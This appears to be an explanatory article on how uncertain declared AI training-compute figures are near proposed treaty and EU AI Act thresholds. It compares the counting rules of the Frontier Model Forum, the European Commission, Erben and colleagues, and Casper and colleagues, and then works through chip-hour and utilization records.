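# Uncertainty budgets for declared AI training compute near a treaty threshold

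## What a training-compute declaration is and why its uncertainty matters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Several research groups have proposed international treaties that would ban or supervise any training run whose total exceeds a fixed limit. Under such a treaty, a developer, or the state in which it works, would report a total for each model. This report is called a training-compute declaration, and the total in it is the declared figure. Engineers estimate this figure instead of measuring it directly, and when a run is near the limit, the error in the estimate can be larger than the gap between the run's total and the limit.

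A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a design called the architecture. Training runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. A language model trains on text cut into short pieces called tokens, and each adjustment makes it slightly better at predicting the next token. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. One such operation, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

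FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures the speed at which a chip does it, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and roughly 10^22 in a year, so 10^24 FLOP would take about a hundred A100s running for a year, and 10^27 would take about a hundred thousand. Chips fall well short of their top speed in training, so real runs need more chips or more time.

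Regulators care about what a model can do, and they use the number of operations in its training as a stand-in. Experiments have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the model's loss, a score of how badly it predicts. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before, and Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Techniques applied after the main training run can also improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

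Proponents defend training compute as a first filter despite its limits, mostly because a developer can calculate it from the plans for a run, before there is any model to test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds practical reasons. Large-scale training needs physical equipment that outsiders can detect and count, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief also warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification. An exact declared figure would settle whether the developer kept to a numerical rule, but not how dangerous the model is.

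### The limits in proposed treaties

No treaty with a compute threshold is in force. The nearest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks by November. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary singled out their agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The reported terms include no limit on training. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). The two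 leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Leading developers have argued for measures other than compute. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that favours capability thresholds over caps on computing power but names no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Compute counts would still be useful under either proposal because, unlike capability tests, they can be estimated without a model to test.

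Treaty drafts that set compute thresholds differ widely in where they put them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify thresholds, and the other four deal with verification and leave the number open. The lowest limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. The other three proposals with thresholds, also from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

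| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; separately, 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
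| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

The strictest proposed ban threshold is a thousand times lower than the loosest. Where a proposal has both a ban and a lower tier, the lower tier starts at a hundredth of the ban threshold. No plausible arithmetic error is as large as a factor of a hundred, so a run close to the ban would already be under supervision, and the supervisors would have records to compare with the declared figure. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues has no lower FLOP tier in the comparison, so there would be fewer records to check a declaration against.

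Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit for post-training, the further training a model receives after the main run. They chose a cautious overall limit because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they expect negotiators to revise it. They describe many near-frontier models of 2025 as only slightly above the ban threshold, citing DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

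The closest rule already in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the systemic-risk duties on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission's guidance accepts an estimate within 30% of the true value. An error of that size matters little when exceeding the threshold only brings extra duties. Under a treaty ban, exceeding the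 threshold would be a violation, and Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans among the responses.

### Error, uncertainty and the uncertainty budget

Developers can calculate a declared figure in two ways. A hardware-based count multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak throughput (the highest FLOP/s a chip can reach) and their utilization (the share of that peak they achieved). An architecture-based count calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the number of tokens processed in training. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standardized method existed. With either method, some inputs are measured and others are assumed, and uncertainty in both kinds carries over to the declared figure.

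In measurement, "error" and "uncertainty" mean different things, though they are near synonyms in everyday speech. An error is the difference between the measured value and the true one. It has a definite size and direction, which are usually unknown. If a tape measure has lost its first centimetre, every reading is one centimetre too long, and anyone who notices can subtract the extra centimetre. Uncertainty is how far the result could reasonably be from the true value after such corrections. A figure with a large uncertainty may happen to be exactly right, but its author would have no way to know.

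Uncertainty is usually stated as a standard deviation, the typical distance of a set of values from their average, and in this form is called standard uncertainty. It can be converted into an interval, a range with a stated probability, usually 95%, of containing the true value. If the possible errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval extends about two standard uncertainties to either side of the declared value. A declaration of 8 × 10^23 FLOP with a standard uncertainty of 5% would therefore have a 95% interval of about 7.2 to 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

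An uncertainty budget is a table that shows where the uncertainty in a result comes from. For example, a room measuring 5.00 metres by 4.00 metres has an area of 20 square metres. The person measuring it can read each side to within about 2 centimetres, and the tape may have stretched or shrunk by 0.2%.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty | Effect on the area | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
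| Reading of the length | 0.02 m | 0.08 m² | 28% |
| Reading of the width | 0.02 m | 0.10 m² | 44% |
| Scale of the tape | 0.2% | 0.08 m² | 28% |

Together, the three give a standard uncertainty of about 0.15 square metres. This is less than their sum of 0.26 because independent errors are seldom all in the same direction. The shares are calculated from the squares of the effects, so the largest effect counts for more than its size suggests. The 95% interval is about 19.7 to 20.3 square metres.

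The table shows that the width is the first measurement to improve, because any error in it is multiplied by the longer side. The same tape measured both sides, so a 0.2% stretch in the tape affects both and changes the area by 0.4%. Compute declarations have the same problem whenever a developer assumes one utilization for every cluster of chips. If that assumption is too low, it is too low for every cluster, and adding more clusters doesn't average out the error.

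### How much was computed, and what counts

Suppose the room has a built-in cupboard with a floor of 1.5 square metres. The room's area is 20 or 21.5 square metres depending on whether cupboards count, and the difference is ten times the standard uncertainty in the table. A laser rangefinder would not settle this, because the person who asked for the area has to say whether it includes cupboards.

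A declared training-compute figure is uncertain in two ways. Measurement uncertainty is doubt about how many operations the computers performed, and boundary uncertainty is doubt about which of those operations belong in the figure. Better records reduce measurement uncertainty, but removing boundary uncertainty requires a boundary rule, a written statement of what to count.

There is disagreement about which computation to count. A recital of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, includes the computation for all activities intended to improve the model before release, and names pre-training (the large main run), the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning (shorter further training on selected data). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws are based on pre-training compute, and that re-measuring the total after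 each fine-tuning is impractical because many downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times. They add that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Those shares date from 2024 and may well be out of date.

Their argument works for a model far from the threshold, but near it, even the range they give is enough to change the outcome. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a pre-training run of 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP with a perfect record of every operation is legal if only pre-training counts. If fine-tuning also counts and adds 1%, the total is 9.6 × 10^23, which is still legal. If it adds 14%, the total is 1.08 × 10^24, and the developer has broken the treaty. None of these differences comes from measurement error. A separate post-training limit, like the 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues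 propose, would also require someone to decide where the main run ends and post-training begins.

When a counting rule is ambiguous, a developer does better to declare one figure for each reading, each with its own interval, so that a reviewer can see whether the choice of reading changes which side of the threshold the total falls on. Widening a single interval to cover both readings would be a mistake, because an interval describes a quantity with one true value, and each reading defines a different quantity. Some items raise doubts about both the rule and the measurement. A crashed training run that the developer discarded counts only if the rule includes it, and if it does, somebody still has to work out how much compute it used.

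### When a 20% error matters

A large uncertainty can be harmless and a small one decisive. Suppose the true total is 20% higher than the declared figure. For a declaration at a tenth of the limit, and for another at 95% of it, the true totals as fractions of the limit are:

0.10 × 1.20 = 0.12, and 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.14.

The first run is still far below the limit, so a reviewer would waste effort by asking for a better estimate. The second exceeds the limit by 14%, though the developer declared it legal and may have believed it. An error can also make a legal run look illegal, as when a developer declares 1.1 times the limit but the figure is 20% too high. If errors can be up to 20% of the declared figure in either direction, compliance is uncertain only for declarations between about 83% and 125% of the limit.

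A ban on training above a compute threshold would give anyone who wants the most capable legal model a reason to stop just short of the limit. Measurement error matters less when the threshold is only a filter for identifying models. Heim and Koessler suspected that the details of measurement hardly matter, because the compute of the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% error corresponds to about seven weeks of growth, and a filter still works if it catches a model seven weeks early or late. Under a ban, growth would no longer carry developers past the limit. Most of today's models are well clear of any given limit, but their spread is a poor guide to how often a treaty body would face a close case, because the ban itself would cause developers to cluster just below the threshold.

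A developer's margin below the threshold can also shrink even if its training runs stay the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a treaty would have to lower its threshold over time, since better algorithms reduce the compute that dangerous capabilities require. Suppose a developer has been training at a tenth of the threshold, with rough records and no reason to improve them. If the threshold falls tenfold, the developer's next run of the same size will be exactly at the new threshold.

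## The main views on how exact and how wide a declaration should be

A declaration is exact if its error is small, and wide if it covers much of the developer's computation. A developer could count the operations of its main run to within 1% and leave out everything else, or roughly estimate everything it computed over two years. An industry association, the European Commission, a group of experts who advised the Commission and a team of three researchers have each published a position on both choices. Other critics doubt that total compute is a good guide to what a model can do. They were all writing about thresholds that bring extra oversight, so a treaty body could not simply copy their tolerances into a ban.

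### The Frontier Model Forum: count what ends up in the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, sets out its position in an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024). It would prefer thresholds based on what models can do, but accepts compute as a stand-in until better measures mature. On that view, a count should include only compute that makes the finished model more capable. The Forum therefore leaves out compute used for abandoned versions and for calculations repeated only to save memory. When a product combines several models that were not trained together, the Forum counts each one separately.

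The Forum also lets the method depend on the circumstances. It regards a calculation from the model's architecture as more precise and often preferable, but a developer may begin by multiplying chip-days by the chips' peak throughput. No chip exceeds its peak, so the result is an upper limit. For example, a developer that rented a hundred Nvidia A100s for six months can't have performed more than about 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 16-bit numbers. That is half the strictest proposed ban, so a finer estimate would not be useful. The Forum would reserve detailed work for cases where comparing the rough result with the threshold shows a need for it. This is the best argument for the Forum's flexibility, and it also applies under a ban.

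The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring some of a model's smaller operations. This limit covers shortcuts in the arithmetic, and the Forum sets no bound on other errors, such as a wrong assumption about utilization. Even 5% can matter near a ban. If the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a developer that declares 9.6 × 10^23 after leaving out 4.9% of the operations actually used about 1.01 × 10^24, which is over the threshold.

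Another of the Forum's rules would not work in a treaty. If a developer makes several variants of one model and more than one exceeds the threshold, the Forum would have it report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months. This saves regulators from testing near-duplicates. Under a ban, every variant above the limit would be a violation, so inspectors would need to know about all of them.

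### The European Commission: within 30%, with the assumptions written down

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the compute thresholds in the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

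For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It argues that training methods are too varied and change too fast for a complete list, but it gives examples of what a provider may leave out, including tests of the finished model and research whose only product was what the staff learned from it. For models below the systemic-risk category, the Commission uses a narrower definition that covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

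The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate within an overall margin of 30% of the reported estimate. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission justifies the margin by the difficulty of obtaining precise estimates, for example before training is complete. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when it becomes known that a model will meet the threshold. This can happen before training starts, when the running time, the utilization and perhaps the amount of data are still plans. Once the run is over, the developer has logs and that part of the justification no longer applies, but the Commission does not ask for a tighter estimate. It also does not explain why the margin is 30% rather than 20% or 50%.

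In the EU, whether a model is classed as a systemic risk depends on more than its training compute. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

The Commission's 30% margin is a share of the reported estimate, not of the true value, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is within the margin if the true total is between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The upper end is above the EU threshold, and the annex on training compute gives no instruction for that case. The Commission does not specify a probability for the margin. A provider that reads it as a 95% interval needs a standard uncertainty of at most about 15%, while one that reads it as a single standard deviation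 can have an uncertainty of 30% and still believe it complies.

The margin appears not to have changed since July 2025. A newsletter from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates Commission guidelines on general-purpose models to 28 April 2026, but this looks like a mistake. The contents it describes match the 2025 guidelines, and it also dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the real publication. At the start of May 2026, the European Commission's download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) still carried the date 18 July 2025 and listed no revised version.

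### The Joint Research Centre's experts: two counts and a test for inclusion

Before it settled its guidelines, the Commission took advice from outside experts through the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), written by four of these experts, proposed a stricter procedure, which includes all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. Lennart Heim had wanted to count only pre-training in his 2024 paper with Leonie Koessler, but the field had changed since then. About 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, went to post-training, a shift the four say they would not have foreseen a year earlier.

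Under their test, computation counts toward the total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They use AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, to show why the second condition is needed. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation, although the moves were tailored to the program's own level and would have been far less useful for training another program. A test like this should outlast a list of techniques, since developers invent new techniques every year and regulators revise lists slowly.

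Erben and colleagues want each developer to report a hardware-based count and an architecture-based count, and they would compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the threshold. In their 23 pairs of such counts, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. At that gap, the mean is about 18% above the lower count. They round this up to 20% and would let developers leave minor operations out of the detailed tracking if these make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. Reporting both counts is also a check on honesty, because chip records normally capture work that a developer has left out of its formula, and a large gap would raise questions.

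The cross-check is the best part of the proposal, and the averaging is the weakest. The 18% is the distance from the geometric mean to each count, not to the true value, and two counts that share a mistake will agree with each other and still be wrong. The factor of 1.4 is an average with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs are much further apart. If two counts differ by a factor of 2, the mean is 41% above the lower one. Chip records also include operations that the formula leaves out on purpose, so averaging the two counts can give a number that is correct under neither definition.

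The 20% allowance is the part least suited to a ban. A developer that tracks 9 × 10^23 FLOP and leaves out just under 20% of the total could have performed 1.12 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues defend their tolerance by arguing that thresholds work in factors of ten, so mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 for one of 4 × 10^25 changes little. They are right for their purpose, which is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They also recommend raising the EU limit to 10^26 FLOP. But a treaty body would have to determine whether a particular model is 5% above the limit or 5% below it, and their reasoning does not depend on that distinction.

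### Casper, Bailey and Schreier: less room for the developer to choose

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, expect developers to exploit any choice that a standard leaves them. They quote the economist Jón Danielsson's maxim that statistical relationships break down once policymakers rely on them. If a low compute figure spares a company from oversight, the company will look for ways to report one, and a narrow definition of training compute gives it several.

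Their main principle is to count all the compute the developer uses upstream of the final system, whether or not the model could have been made without it. This includes work on data and the training of a teacher model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. They exempt open resources that anyone can obtain for free, though regulators may want to count a resource that the same developer released shortly before, because companies could otherwise publish half-finished models to avoid declaring the compute used to train them. They also exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society. Developers may use reasonable estimates, but would have to file an itemised report that an auditor can check. The report would give each activity's purpose and calculation, and the reasons for any exemption or estimate.

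Under the remaining principles, development cost would have a separate limit from compute, because each limit can catch what the other misses. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how many operations they took, but it has an invoice showing what they cost. Regulators would also regularly update the thresholds and the accounting rules.

Casper and colleagues argue that the Forum's rules would let developers keep large parts of the development process out of sight, because the rules use a context-dependent method, count only models trained end to end, and exclude recomputed and discarded work. In their main example, a company could use a lot of compute to train a teacher model, train a small student on its outputs and declare only the student. They credited the Commission's draft with counting the compute used to train teacher models, but the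 final guidelines let providers leave it out.

This is the most convincing account of how a determined developer would behave under a ban, but the rule it describes would be hard to apply. Every company's experiments feed into its later models, and Casper and colleagues concede that some grey areas are inevitable. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models from one teacher. If each model's declaration has to include all of the teacher's training compute, the same operations appear in ten declarations, and under a ban all ten models could be illegal although none of them is large. The exemption for safety work raises a similar difficulty. Erben and colleagues warn against it because safety techniques often improve capabilities as well. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would require the developer to produce a justification that outsiders can audit.

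### The critics: an exact total of the wrong thing

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI training, wrote *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) with policy writers from Google DeepMind. They argue that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced better models. Since then, they say, developers have found uses of compute with far higher returns. Models also gain abilities from tools that companies attach after training, which add nothing to the training compute total.

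Their clearest example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. OpenAI gave o1-high extra training in reasoning and lets it think for longer before it answers. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test called MATH. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and thinks that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The estimate is admittedly a guess, since OpenAI has not published the figures or confirmed that o1-high was built on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning (training by reward), which took about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

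Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* (2024) questions using compute thresholds as a governance strategy at all, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

If that is right, the extra training that turned one model into a much better one could fit inside the Commission's 30% margin. Two developers could declare identical totals, both correct to within 1%, for models of very different ability. Epoch AI and its co-authors still think compute metrics have real advantages, for example that auditors can check a total after training and compare it across organisations. They would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and combine it with tests of what those models can do.

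A ban would still need a reliable total, just as the police need a calibrated speed gun although speed is an imperfect predictor of accidents. The critics' evidence matters most for what declarations should contain. If an operation spent on reasoning training improves a model more than one spent on pre-training, regulators will learn more from a breakdown by type of work than from another decimal place in the total.

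### The case for an itemised interval

Other fields that report estimates have settled on a breakdown with an uncertainty for each item. Laboratories that follow the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* draw up uncertainty budgets like the one for the room's area. Some entries come from repeated readings, and others rest on judgement, such as how far to trust a maker's data sheet. The method treats both kinds alike once they are expressed as numbers. This suits a training run, which a developer performs once and cannot repeat just to collect statistics.

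Greenhouse-gas reporting is an even closer parallel, because governments calculate most of their emissions rather than measure them. They multiply the tonnes of each fuel burned by the gas released per tonne, much as an engineer multiplies chip-hours by throughput and utilization. Under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidelines, countries should estimate an uncertainty for each source category and for the national total.

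Two of the positions on training compute come close to asking for an uncertainty budget. The European Commission wants providers to document the uncertainties in their estimates, and Casper and colleagues want an itemised report with a justified estimate for each activity. Neither asks providers to quantify the uncertainty in each item and give an interval for the total.

The interval leaves fewer declarations in doubt than a flat margin does when a developer has good records. With a margin of 30% and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, every declaration between about 7.7 × 10^23 and 1.43 × 10^24 is in doubt, however good the records are. A developer that can show an interval of 10% either way is in doubt only between 9.1 × 10^23 and 1.11 × 10^24. If the declaration is itemised, a treaty body can also revise its boundary rule without starting again, because it can subtract the line for any type of work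 that no longer counts, along with that line's uncertainty.

The Forum's step-by-step approach is a good answer to the objection that uncertainty budgets are burdensome, since a developer at a hundredth of the limit should not have to write one. False confidence is a more serious problem. An engineer who has no idea how much compute went into some purchased data can still enter "20%" in a table, and the result will look as scientific as the entries based on logs. Climate reporting offers only partial reassurance, because countries use the uncertainties mainly to find out where better data would help most, and nobody faces criminal penalties over the width of the interval.

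### Accuracy, content and the benefit of the doubt

The Forum's 5%, the experts' 20% and the Commission's 30% limit different things. The Forum's figure caps the effect of shortcuts in the arithmetic, the experts' figure caps the minor work that a developer may leave out of its detailed tracking, and only the Commission's covers the total error. Only Erben and colleagues derive their figure from data, namely Epoch AI's estimates for 23 models. A developer's count from complete logs of its own run ought to be more accurate than those estimates, though how much more accurate depends mostly on how well the developer knows its utilization.

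Disagreement about what to count can change the total much more. For example, a company might use 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a model's main run and fine-tuning, 1.0 × 10^23 to generate some of its training text privately with the company's own unreleased teacher model, 5.0 × 10^23 to train that teacher, and 1.5 × 10^23 on versions it abandoned.

| Position | What it would count here | Total |
|---|---|---|
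| Frontier Model Forum | main run and fine-tuning | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Erben and colleagues | main run and fine-tuning | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| European Commission | the same, and generating the text | 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Casper and colleagues | everything | 1.59 × 10^24 FLOP |

The Forum does not mention generated text, so its row follows Casper and colleagues' reading that the Forum counts only end-to-end training. The Commission's row assumes that the abandoned versions helped the model only through what the staff learned from them. The company would violate a ban at 10^24 FLOP under one standard and comply under the other three, and the largest total is almost twice the smallest.

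The positions also differ, more in spirit than in stated rules, on whether uncertainty should count for or against the developer. The Forum trusts the developer to choose a suitable method, and the Commission relies on the provider's best judgement. Erben and colleagues presume that computation counts unless clear criteria exclude it, while Casper and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims an exemption. The choice also determines whether developers have a reason to measure well. If a treaty body accepts any declaration whose interval reaches below the limit, developers gain from being vague. If the whole interval must be below the limit, a developer with a 30% margin must stop at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while one that reduces its margin to 10% can continue to 9.1 × 10^23.

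## Counting from chip records: peak throughput, precision, hours and utilization

Whether a developer can defend an interval of 10% or only one of 30% depends largely on its records. Chip records are the obvious place to start, because a company that rents or owns thousands of expensive chips keeps track of them. Written as a formula, the hardware-based count is:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak throughput of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilization. The European Commission gives this formula in its guidelines, and Erben and colleagues recommend it as the main method for regulators. A 10% error in any one factor changes the total by 10%.

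Engineers may calculate utilization differently. They may divide by the chip's 16-bit peak or its 8-bit peak, and average over every hour the company paid for or only the hours when training ran smoothly. If utilization is then multiplied by a different peak or number of hours from those used to calculate it, the declared total can be wrong even if all four numbers in the formula are correct.

### Peak throughput

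Chip makers calculate peak throughput instead of measuring it. They multiply the number of arithmetic units on the chip by the operations each unit completes per clock cycle and by the clock speed. The Nvidia A100 has 432 units for matrix arithmetic. Each completes 512 operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle, and the clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second:

432 × 512 × 1.41 × 10^9 = 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

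A chip under heavy load often slows its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. If an A100 averages 1.3 billion cycles a second, its peak throughput is 288 trillion FLOP/s, 8% below the datasheet figure.

Whether the developer should correct for a slower clock depends on how it measured utilization. If its engineers divided the achieved speed by 312 trillion, the slower clock has already lowered U, and reducing H as well would count the slowdown twice. If U is the share of clock cycles in which the arithmetic units were active, H should be the peak throughput at the actual clock speed. A developer that logged the clock speed can defend a standard uncertainty of about 1%. Without a log, someone has to estimate it. Suppose the clock ran at 85% to 100% of its rated speed, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard uncertainty is then half the width of the range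 divided by the square root of 3, which is 4.3 percentage points around a midpoint of 92.5%, or about 5% of the midpoint.

A much larger error comes from figures that assume sparsity. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, but only for models in which half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the figure includes them. Without that assumption the peak, called the dense peak, is 989 trillion. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters, so the dense peak is the right one even for a developer that does train with sparsity. However, 1,979 trillion is also the H100's dense peak on 8-bit numbers, so a reviewer who finds that figure in a declaration with no number format can't tell whether it is correct or twice too high. The developer should state the format and use the dense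 peak, because a possible factor of two that anyone can settle from the datasheet doesn't belong in an uncertainty budget.

The Commission tells developers who train on several types of chip to average the peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and to treat periods with different numbers of chips separately. This works if every type reaches the same utilization. If a developer uses 1,000 H100s at 45% of their peak and 1,000 A100s at 30%, an H100 achieves 445 trillion FLOP/s and an A100 94 trillion, or 539 trillion for the pair. Using the average peak of 650 trillion and the average utilization of 37.5% gives 488 trillion for the pair, which is 9% too low. With the two utilizations swapped, this method gives a total 12% too high. A separate line for each type of chip removes the error and adds no work for a company that already logs its chips by type.

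Chips with the same peak throughput can have different utilization. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with US export rules. It has practically the same 16-bit peak as the H100, but the links between chips in one server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). Chips that wait longer for data compute less, so a utilization figure from an H100 cluster is a poor guide to an H800 cluster. Some newer chips aren't built around ordinary matrix multiplication, and their makers' FLOP/s figures refer to a different kind of operation. For a run on such chips, a count from the model's arithmetic is safer.

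### Chip-hours

N × L is the number of chip-hours, and a developer usually has three records of it. Invoices show how many chips the company reserved and for how long. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, logs when each job started and stopped. The training program logs the time of every step.

These records can differ a lot without any of them being wrong. Suppose a developer reserves 2,112 chips for 60 days, keeps 64 of them as spares, and trains on the other 2,048 for 54 days. The invoice shows 3.04 million chip-hours and the training log 2.65 million. If the developer multiplies the invoiced hours by a utilization that its engineers measured while training was running, it overstates the training compute by 15%. Most of the difference comes from the six days when nothing was training. In a real run, much of that time goes to crashes and repairs.

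The figures published for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, show how easily a calculated figure can be mistaken for a logged one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, a total of 2.788 million. These figures exclude earlier research and test runs. The report also gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which, multiplied by the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pre-training, is exactly 2.664 million. Zhao and colleagues later reported a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, which also works out at about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens.

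The 2.664 million hours are probably the chip time the run would need at full speed without interruptions, so they are the right number to multiply by a utilization measured at full speed. An inspector who compared them with rental contracts would probably find more hours in the contracts and might suspect the developer of hiding something, even though both figures were correct.

Reviewers can't expect a log for every chip in the largest runs. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, a hardware failure occurs about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips taking part, their average utilization and the total running time. Averages are good enough if they all cover the same hours.

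If a developer's scheduler log and training log agree after it removes spare and idle chips, it can defend a standard uncertainty of about 1% for chip-hours. An invoice alone gives only an upper limit. If the staff judge that between 80% and 100% of the invoiced hours went into the run, with every value in that range equally likely, the estimate is 90% of those hours, with a standard uncertainty of about 6%.

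### Three measures of utilization

GPU utilization, as shown by Nvidia's monitoring tool, is the easiest percentage to obtain but the least useful. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip on which most developers train.) The figure is the share of time in which the chip was running at least one program, however little of the chip that program used, so a chip that spends an hour copying data shows 100%. According to Zhao and colleagues, as many as 20 of the processor blocks on each H800 did nothing but handle communication between chips during DeepSeek-V3's training. The tool would record that as busy time. Erben and colleagues add that the reading can't separate two jobs that share a chip.

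The European guidelines make this worse because the Commission defines U as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation", which is nearly the name of the figure in the monitoring tool. A provider that takes the phrase literally will enter something like 95%. The formula is correct only if U is the achieved share of peak throughput, which is how Erben and colleagues define it.

Hardware counters are better because they record the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units were active. But a compute count based on these readings will usually be too high, because a matrix unit can be active without working at full capacity. The counters also include work that the boundary rule may exclude, such as tests of the model that run on the same chips.

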